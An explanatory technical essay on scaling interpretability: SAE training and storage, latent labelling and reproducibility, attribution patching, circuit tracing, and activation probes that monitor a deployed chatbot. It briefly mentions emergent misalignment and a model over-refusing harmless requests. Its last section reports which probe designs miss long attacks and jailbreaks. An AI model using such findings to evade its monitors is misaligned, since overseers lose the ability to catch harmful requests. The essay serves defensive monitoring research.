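*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is Google DeepMind's release of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. The SAEs cover three places in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions and a few layers of the 27-billion one. Most are small, with 16,000 to 131,000 latents, and only a handful reach a million. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute, or about 450 days of the hypothetical service's traffic by the 6N rule.

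Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. With stored activations, a team can retrain an SAE with new settings without running the language model again. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

The same trade-off applies to the hypothetical model. Running it over 16 billion tokens takes 16 days of the service's computing, and training one SAE with a million latents on the resulting activations takes about 11 more. Training one for each of the 80 layers takes about two and a half years of the service's computing, but running the model still takes 16 days if the company can store 21 petabytes of activations.

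Stored activations are hard to read fast enough for SAE training, because an SAE has only two layers and processes data very quickly. On eight of Google's TPU chips, an SAE with 131,000 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. Each activation takes up about 14 KB, so training at that speed means reading 1.3 GB a second from disk, thousands of times what the same tokens would need as text. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives a similar figure for eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share one server that read each batch once and kept it in a buffer. Jobs that fell behind picked up the missed batches later, so different SAEs were trained on the data in different orders. The team accepted this for the sake of speed.

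*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the coverage to every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have one with a million. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first release.

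An SAE's quality still depends on its position in the model. In both releases, replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions did more damage in the residual stream than at the output of a single block. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas one block adds only a small part of it. McDougall and colleagues briefly retrained a few SAEs with an extra penalty for changing the model's predictions. They also adapted the SAEs to the chat versions of the models by training them further on those models' own answers. A company with a chatbot would also need to do this, because an SAE trained only on web pages may handle conversations less well.

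### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations, and an SAE trained on them in order can learn patterns that come only from the order. Engineers therefore shuffle the activations first, which is easy when they fit in one machine's memory. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes shuffling a dataset that had reached 100 TB, or 100 billion activations of 1 KB each.

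Its first solution divided the shuffled output among many jobs. Each job read the entire dataset and kept only the activations that belonged in its share. If each job could hold 100 GB, a 100 TB dataset would need 1,000 jobs, which together would read 100 petabytes. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days.

The replacement works in passes. Suppose again that each job can hold 100 GB:

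1. In the first pass, each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 GB, shuffles it and writes it out as 100 files of 1 GB. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. The problem is now 100 separate shuffles of 1 TB.
2. The second pass does the same to each terabyte, which leaves 10,000 shuffles of 10 GB.
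3. In the third pass, each 10 GB group fits in memory, so a job shuffles it and writes out the result.

The three passes read 300 TB in total, about 1/330 of what the first method would read. Each extra pass multiplies the amount of data the method can handle by 100, so four passes would be enough for 100 petabytes. Anthropic acknowledges that better methods exist, but this one was quick to build and removed the bottleneck.

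Fully shuffling the activations may be unnecessary. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them only within groups of about a million. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, each group takes up about 14 GB and fits on one machine. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much but did not test this.

### Examples and labels for millions of latents

A trained SAE is a list of unnamed directions. To find out what a latent means, researchers look at passages that activate it. Anthropic searches 100 million tokens for such passages. For 34 million latents, a full table of values would have 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, nearly all of them zero, so its pipeline keeps only what it will show:

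1. It splits both the text and the latents into parts. Each job takes one part of each and records, for every latent, the K tokens that activate it most and 10K random tokens that activate it at all.
2. Another set of jobs, each responsible for some of the latents, merges these lists across the whole dataset.
3. To display an example, the program also needs the latent's values on the surrounding words. The examples for any one latent lie scattered across the dataset, and at first each job had to hunt for them. Anthropic added a pass in which each job reads one stretch of the dataset and saves the activations needed for each group of latents in a separate file.
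4. A last set of jobs opens these files, computes the values on the surrounding words and writes the results for the website.

The random examples matter because the examples that activate a latent most strongly can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects to names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". It argues that most of the text that activates this latent has nothing to do with the bridge, and that only the strongest activations fit the name.

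Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so a language model writes the labels. A model then tests each label by using it to predict which other passages activate the latent. If writing a label takes 1,500 tokens and testing it takes another 1,500, labelling one million latents takes 3 billion tokens. With the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, that would take three days' worth of the service's computing, compared with 11 days' worth for training the SAE. Labelling one million latents in each of the 80 layers would take 240 days' worth, though a smaller model could do it with less computing.

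Testing a latent's label more thoroughly takes much more computation. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on an existing test, even though the latent is inactive for most uses of the word. Catching such errors means checking many passages where the label applies but the latent is inactive. They found that this took an extremely large amount of computation with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used a simpler program that describes latents as word patterns instead.

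Scores from the cheaper tests are unreliable for individual latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents per experiment on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these four choices caused more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, in every test and on both models. In one test on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7 percent.

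Some of this variation is legitimate, since a latent that detects computer code will do badly on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Although average scores stayed fairly stable, the ten best-scoring latents on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another in three of the four tests. The averages may therefore be good enough for describing a whole dictionary. A team that plans to act on one particular latent should repeat the process on several draws. Using five draws would increase the computing needed for a million latents from three days to 15.

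### Same data, different latents

Repeating the labelling doesn't help if the latents themselves depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same Llama 3 8B activations with different seeds. Only about 30 percent of the latents in one run had a match in another, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026).

Too little training data could be part of the explanation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions) with those of the same latent in the larger run. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens.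 These are the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | Latents recovered, ReLU with L1 penalty | Latents recovered, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction was only slightly worse with 5 million tokens, about seven minutes of the hypothetical service's traffic, than with 500 million. Classifying text with a single latent was also about as accurate. A team that cares only about such measures can use a tenth of the data or less, but its individual latents may not reappear in a larger run. In one loosely matched pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code.

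Delisle and Tan found a more specific cause of instability. In many models, a few dimensions have extremely large values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. Because of these massive activations, up to 99.9 percent of the variance can lie along a single direction, so an SAE can explain nearly all the variance while reconstructing the other directions poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

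The dominant direction also distorts any ranking of latents by importance, which researchers measure by setting a latent to zero and seeing how much worse the model's predictions get. A TopK SAE can reproduce the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. The loss is the same either way, so each run learns a different combination. Removing one latent from such a combination upsets the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so the latent ranks as important. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in the affected models had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

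The remedy takes little extra computation. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 latents then recurred in the affected models. They trained their SAEs on only 5 million tokens, a volume at which Ghosh and colleagues found latents especially unreliable, but the improvement came without more data. The remedy matters little for Gemma 2, where about 90 percent of the top latents recurred without it.

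Restoring a small L1 penalty also worked. On GPT-2, it raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6 to 95 percent and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1 percent. Paulo and Belrose had already found that SAEs with the L1 penalty agree more across seeds, and the table above shows the same pattern. TopK improved reconstruction by dropping the penalty, but apparently reduced reproducibility.

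Neither remedy stabilises the whole dictionary. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44 to 68 percent of latents recurred across runs. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents mostly carry little information and that groups of them cover the same region of activation space in every run. A team can therefore have more confidence in a group of related latents than in any one of its members.

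Storing activations makes it practical to train several SAEs and keep only the latents that recur across them. For one layer of the hypothetical model, training three SAEs would take about 1.8 times as much compute as training one, because all three can use the same 16 billion activations.

### Whether a simple probe would do

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task by comparing classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary probes trained directly on activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar comparison in March. Both groups found that the SAEs added little. Van der Ben and colleagues also describe SAEs as not consistently better than simpler baselines on practical tasks.

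This result makes sense because the encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. A probe also has only 8,192 weights, about a millionth as many as the encoder. Earlier evidence looked more favourable partly because the baseline was weaker. Gao and colleagues found that single latents beat single dimensions of the residual stream across 61 classification tasks, but a trained probe combines all the dimensions.

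*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that DeepMind's team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, though the same post released the team's largest collection of them. McDougall and colleagues explain that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and to trace circuits, the chains of components that produce an answer.

The main argument for SAEs is that they can help when nobody knows what to look for. Training a probe for deception requires examples of deception. If the chatbot company knows only that some conversations go wrong, it has no specific property to train a probe on, but it can use an SAE to list the latents that are more active in the bad conversations than in ordinary ones and read their labels for clues. van der Ben and colleagues cite work that used SAEs to detect and reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model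 on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in general.

Some of these uses rely on the rankings that Delisle and Tan found unstable. As Delisle and Tan point out, researchers choose latents by importance when they trace circuits and look for spurious cues in a classifier. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether SAEs beat simple baselines, including methods that don't use the model's internals, on any practical tasks. For the chatbot company, the obvious baseline is to give a language model both sets of conversations and ask how they differ.

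An investigation of this kind can run offline. Putting 10,000 suspicious conversations through the model and all 80 SAEs would take about 5 percent of one day's computing. If a latent explains the problem, the company can monitor that latent alone or use it to find examples for training a probe. Either way, monitoring takes a negligible share of the compute used in a forward pass.

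## Tracing circuits in large models

A latent's label describes what the latent responds to, but not what made it active or how it affected the answer. To learn that, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They have to find the components that matter among millions of candidates in a large model.

### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching tests a component by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one important detail. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one prompt says the city is Barcelona and asks for the country, and the other does the same for Beijing. The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the Barcelona prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value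 from the Beijing run. The rest of the model computes its output using the replaced value. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component carried information about the city.

Let a be the component's activation in the Barcelona run, a′ its activation in the Beijing run, and L(·) the loss on "Spain" when the component takes a given value. The effect of the patch is

effect = L(a′) − L(a)

Each component needs its own forward pass, because every patch changes what the later layers compute. Researchers often count the same neuron at two token positions as two components, since a circuit may move information from one word to another. Counted this way, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron components for a 1,024-token prompt, and the hypothetical chatbot has about 917 million for a 400-token prompt.

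The result of activation patching also depends on how the researcher sets up the test. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) describes many variants, which differ in choices such as how to corrupt the prompt and how to measure the effect, and finds little consensus on which to use. Researchers have to run the model again to check whether a finding holds under a different setup.

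### One backward pass for all components

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it in a write-up of an unfinished project at Anthropic. The idea is to treat the loss as a straight line near the component's original value:

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Subtracting L(a) from both sides gives the estimate

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

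A forward pass on the Barcelona prompt gives the value of a for every component, and one on the Beijing prompt gives a′. One backward pass through the Barcelona run then gives every gradient. This backward pass skips the gradients for the weights, so it takes about as much computing as a forward pass, and the whole sweep takes about as much as three forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to rank the components, then patch the top ones properly to remove false positives. A component wrongly ranked near the bottom is a bigger problem, because nobody will test it.

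Saturated attention is one cause of such misses. An attention head converts scores into weights between 0 and 1, and near either end the weights barely change with the score. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9975 in the original run, and the patch would lower its score by 6, which would reduce the weight to 0.5. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.015, about 33 times smaller than the actual drop of 0.4975.

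Another cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. A 10 percent error in the indirect effect could change it to −9.9, which would reduce the estimated total to 0.1 and move the component far down the ranking.

An improved version called AtP\* addresses both saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This adds less than two forward passes for all heads together. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer removes some of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects no longer cancel in every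 estimate. An 80-layer model needs 80 extra backward passes, or about 40 if the program reuses intermediate results.

With overhead limited to 10 percent, the hypothetical service could afford the following:

| Method, for a 400-token prompt | Forward passes | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every neuron at every position | 917 million | one every 12.6 years |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 67,000 a day |
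| AtP\*, without reuse | up to 85 | at least 2,350 a day |
| Attribution patching, then 1,000 real patches | 1,003 | 199 a day |

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, such as patching components in groups, and AtP\* found some that attribution patching missed. Most of the improvement for attention heads came from the saturation fix. The cancellation fix helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation in one pair often doesn't occur in others. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

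They also offer a check for what the filter missed. The program patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. It uses the differences to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden, at a chosen confidence level. This takes much less computation than testing every component, but it assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up. The straight-line estimate may also be less accurate for larger parts such as whole layers, where a patch changes more at once.

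A circuit also includes the connections between components. If each head and each feed-forward block counts as one component, the hypothetical model has about 13 million possible connections, before counting token positions. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to connections and removed the least important ones. This still took two forward passes and one backward pass, and it outperformed the existing automated methods, which perform the patching instead of approximating it.

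### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Before 2023, researchers had mostly traced circuits in small models, such as GPT-2 Small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, which has 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model has to work out which answer is correct and then produce the matching letter, and the paper examines only the second step. Smaller models can't match answers to letters. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32 percent when the researchers instead scored the text of each answer. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent on letters.

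Lieberum and colleagues avoided patching every component by calculating, from ordinary forward passes, how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. They could do this because the residual stream is a sum. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six subjects they used.

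One group of heads attends from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copies it. Another group, earlier in the model, supplies the information about which answer is right. To find out how the copying heads identify the right letter, the team compressed the vectors they compare. Three dimensions were enough to preserve performance, and the team guessed that these dimensions encoded something like "the Nth item in a list".

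That guess held only in part. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself performed poorly, and the copying heads hardly seemed to contribute. So the heads respond partly to position in a list and partly to the particular letters A to D. A description that fits ordinary exam questions could therefore lead to wrong predictions about the model's behaviour on unusual prompts.

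The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the team patched them. Later components may have compensated for the change, but the paper has no satisfying explanation for this discrepancy. The team also did not explore most of the circuit before the final step.

The computing was manageable, since the main measurements needed only 128 prompts and one patching experiment for each of 45 components. Human labour was the main constraint. Lieberum and colleagues describe finding and classifying components by hand as very labour-intensive, and they call for automating it.

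### Anthropic's replacement model

Anthropic automated much of this work in March 2025. Heads and neurons are difficult to use as the units of a circuit because each one has several unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a network of latents that are easier to interpret.

An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts its output. It therefore imitates what the block does. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

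ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ)

where f(j) holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer j, and D(j→ℓ) is the decoder that carries them to layer ℓ. Without this design, a model that passes a concept along unchanged for ten layers would need a new latent for it at each one, and the graph would show a chain of ten near-copies.

The drawback of cross-layer transcoders is that they need many decoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current commercial model. They say the initial training may take substantial resources but is worthwhile, because one transcoder serves every later investigation. For the hypothetical 80-layer model, 30 million latents spread evenly over the layers would need about 10 trillion decoder weights, roughly 140 times as many weights as the model itself has. If the program multiplied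 every weight, training on 16 billion tokens would take about 19 years of the service's computing, compared with about 11 months for transcoders that write only to their own layer. A program can avoid much of the decoder computation by skipping inactive latents, which are the majority at any time, but it still has to train and store the weights.

The transcoder is an imperfect substitute. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

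To study a particular prompt, the team corrects the substitute. It adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer, and it freezes the attention weights at the values from the original run. The output then matches exactly. It also becomes possible to split the input of any latent into a sum of contributions from earlier ones, where

contribution of s to t = strength of s × weight of the connection from s to t

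If three earlier latents contribute 4, 3 and −1, the target latent receives a total of 6. An attribution graph shows each active latent as a point and each contribution as an arrow. One backward pass from a latent computes all the arrows leading into it.

About a hundred latents are active per token, so a 400-token prompt would have about 40,000 active latents and need a backward pass for each. These passes skip the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. If each backward pass took a tenth of the compute of a forward pass, one graph would take as much compute as about 4,000 forward passes, and the service could produce 50 graphs a day within its 10 percent overhead.

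The complete graph is too big to read, since even short prompts can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many points and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour, but it often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then groups similar latents and follows the main paths by hand.

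In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and from there to "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the method can't explain because it freezes the attention weights.

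Anthropic used the method to study ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found evidence, for example, that the model sometimes represents ideas in a form shared between languages. But the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. If reading one graph takes three hours, finding one useful graph would take a researcher about 12 hours, and reading all 50 of the service's daily graphs would occupy about 19 people working eight hours a day.

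Goodfire has since replicated circuit tracing for a simple mechanism, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### When the graph is wrong

A graph can match the model's output exactly without following the model's own steps. Suppose the original model uses A to compute B, and then B to compute C. A cross-layer transcoder can let A write directly to the layer where C appears, skipping B. The output stays the same, and the training penalty favours this shortcut because fewer latents are active. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

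This is a serious problem for anyone auditing a model's reasoning, because the missing middle step may be the one that matters. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by strengthening or weakening a latent in the original model and checking whether the other latents change as expected from the graph. The changes were mostly in the expected direction, with some deviations. A company should run such tests on any path it plans to rely on.

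Graphs can also change because of near-ties between latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) traces this problem to the rule that keeps only the k strongest latents. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 10, 5.0 and 4.9. If an upstream edit lowers the second score to 4.8, the third latent replaces the second. The second latent's value then falls from 5.0 to zero and the third's jumps from zero to 4.9, although no score moved by more than 0.2. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection fixed, so it misses the swap.

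Such swaps are common. Li switched off one latent at a time in five pairs of public SAEs for Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. This changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases, and latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change. Reselecting the top k latents after applying the predicted change cut the typical error on the main pair from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

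However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting what the model would do. In a test on matching verbs to their subjects, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for assuming that nothing changed. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the jump, but Li's test held that error fixed. Many of the swaps therefore come from the SAE's cutoff and have little effect on the model. Li also found that rerunning the next block was faster than using the corrected graph, taking 2.9 milliseconds instead of 10.3 for 48 edits on an A100 GPU.

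The same cutoff makes it harder to compare graphs from SAEs trained with different seeds, whose latents already differ. Li rewrote the latents of one SAE as combinations of another's, which reproduced 85 percent of the original graph. When each graph kept only its own selected latents, this fell to 47 percent. Adding back the 10 percent of unselected latents closest to the cutoff made up most of the difference. A team that finds a surprising path should therefore check the latents just below the cutoff before concluding that a second SAE contradicts it.

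It isn't clear how far this applies to Anthropic's graphs. Li's only pair of SAEs without a top-k rule was much less affected, with an error of 0.075 for the ordinary graph. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, whose values also jump at a threshold, but whether one latent passes its threshold doesn't depend on the values of the others.

### Training models that are easier to trace

These methods all analyze models that weren't designed to be understood. An alternative is to train models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, trains models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each component has only a few connections and there are fewer paths to trace.

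The researchers removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on a set of simple tasks. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it tested. One of those dense models was Pythia-70M, about a thousandth the size of the hypothetical chatbot.

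The 16-fold gain comes from comparing models that predict text about equally well, and training a sparse model to that level takes a lot of compute. GPUs are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a GPU that multiplies the full matrix does a thousand multiplications for each useful one. Serving every token requires this extra computation, as does training, so even a modest amount would rule out a weight-sparse chatbot at the hypothetical company's scale.

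OpenAI's researchers propose a way to use sparse models without serving them. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert activations between the two. Training also requires that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. An investigator could study a behaviour in the sparse model and apply the findings to the dense one. The company would pay to train the sparse model once and continue to serve the original.

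Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, claim that a model can be made interpretable without giving up much. Their company, Guide Labs, built a diffusion language model called Steerling-8B. It learns by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output step, a concept module splits the model's final activation into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of the contributions from these parts, and an operator can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing its term in the sum.

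The names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs extracted tags from millions of documents, merged the tags, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens. The concept module accounts for 4 percent of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to account for less than 1 percent in the largest models. These percentages don't include the work of labelling.

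To measure the penalty, they trained diffusion and next-word models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents and no penalty that grows with size. The models also got better at predicting concepts as they grew. The comparison is fair because each model with the module has a counterpart of the same type without it. But if the exponents relate loss to compute, even a small, fixed offset would widen the gap as compute increases, though slowly.

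The comparison with other companies' models is weaker evidence. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in data and design, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the drop in score caused by making the model interpretable.

Guide Labs' result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the two designs make different parts of the model interpretable. Sparse weights make the computation easier to follow from layer to layer. Steerling's module labels the concepts that feed the final step, but an ordinary dense transformer still computes how strongly each concept applies. If the model refuses a harmless request because a "weapons" concept is too strong, an operator can see that and weaken the concept. Finding out why the concept became so strong would still require patching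 or a graph.

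## Probes that monitor a deployed model

If the chatbot company knows what it wants to catch, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, it can train a probe on labelled examples and run it on every request. The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. With 8,192 numbers per activation, this takes about 16,000 operations per token, while the forward pass takes 1.4 × 10¹¹, about 8.5 million times as many. Probing all of a day's requests takes less than a quarter of the computation needed to serve one average request.

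Probes need so little compute because they reuse activations the model has already produced to answer. A separate classifier must process the conversation from scratch, and even one with 8 billion parameters needs about a million times as many operations per token as the probe. The probe can also run on the GPU that holds the activation, so the system only has to send out one score per token instead of a 16 KB vector.

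Measured running times are also small. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on an 8-billion-parameter model ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. *ROM* (2026) added a detector with about 38 MB of weights to another 8-billion-parameter model's generation loop to flag overthinking, and the detector took 0.3 to 0.4 percent of each step's time.

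### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe scores every token, but the company needs one decision per request. A mean-pooled linear probe takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, n is the number of tokens and w holds the learned weights. The program flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold.

Other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a network with two layers of width 100. On the hypothetical model, this would take about 1.7 million operations per token, or 0.001 percent of a forward pass. Several heads then read the result, each with its own learned vectors. In an attention probe, a vector q sets how much weight a token gets, and a vector v sets how harmful it looks:

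score = Σ over heads [ Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) ]

MultiMax, a design from the same paper, has no weights. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token:

score = Σ over heads [ maxⱼ (v · yⱼ) ]

A rolling-mean attention probe computes the attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, this is

score = maxₜ [ Σ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ) ], with j running from t − 9 to t

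Suppose a text contains one harmful sentence of 20 tokens, each with a score of 8, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token about 400 times the weight of a harmless one, and that any total above zero triggers a flag. With one head, the probes give these totals:

| Length of text | Mean | Attention | Rolling mean | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
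| 100 tokens | 0.8 | 7.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.98 | 3.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 million tokens | −1.00 | −0.93 | 8 | 8 |

A probe that averages over tokens misses the harmful sentence once the text reaches 10,000 tokens. An attention probe still detects it in longer texts, but at a million tokens there is so much harmless text that it outweighs the sentence. Both designs based on a maximum still detect the sentence at that length.

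A maximum is also more prone to false alarms on long texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above zero by chance, MultiMax will wrongly flag about 0.4 percent of 400-token prompts and nearly all 900,000-token ones. The rolling mean is less sensitive to these chance scores. For example, an evenly weighted window with one token at 8 and nine at −1 averages −0.1, which is still below zero.

All of these designs can process a new token without reprocessing the earlier text. For each head, an attention probe only has to store the current average and the logarithm of the total weight so far, and update both with each token. The rolling version also has to store the scores from the last ten tokens.

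### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because legitimate security work looks much like an attack. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model.

The team trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on several kinds of data that were not in the training set. No prompt appeared in more than one split.

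| Type of prompt | In training data | Used to set the threshold | In test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmless and harmful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | No | No | Yes |
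| Newly generated attacks | No | No | Yes |

The team tried to make the test examples differ from the training examples even when both included the same type of prompt. For example, it trained the probes for ordinary short prompts on traffic from one Google product and tested them on coding requests from another. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

The team compared probes by a weighted average of their error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Real attacks are rare, so a high false alarm rate would mostly affect innocent users.

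| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.17% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
| The same design, scored with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 3.58% | 2.50% |
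| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 3.33% | 2.38% |
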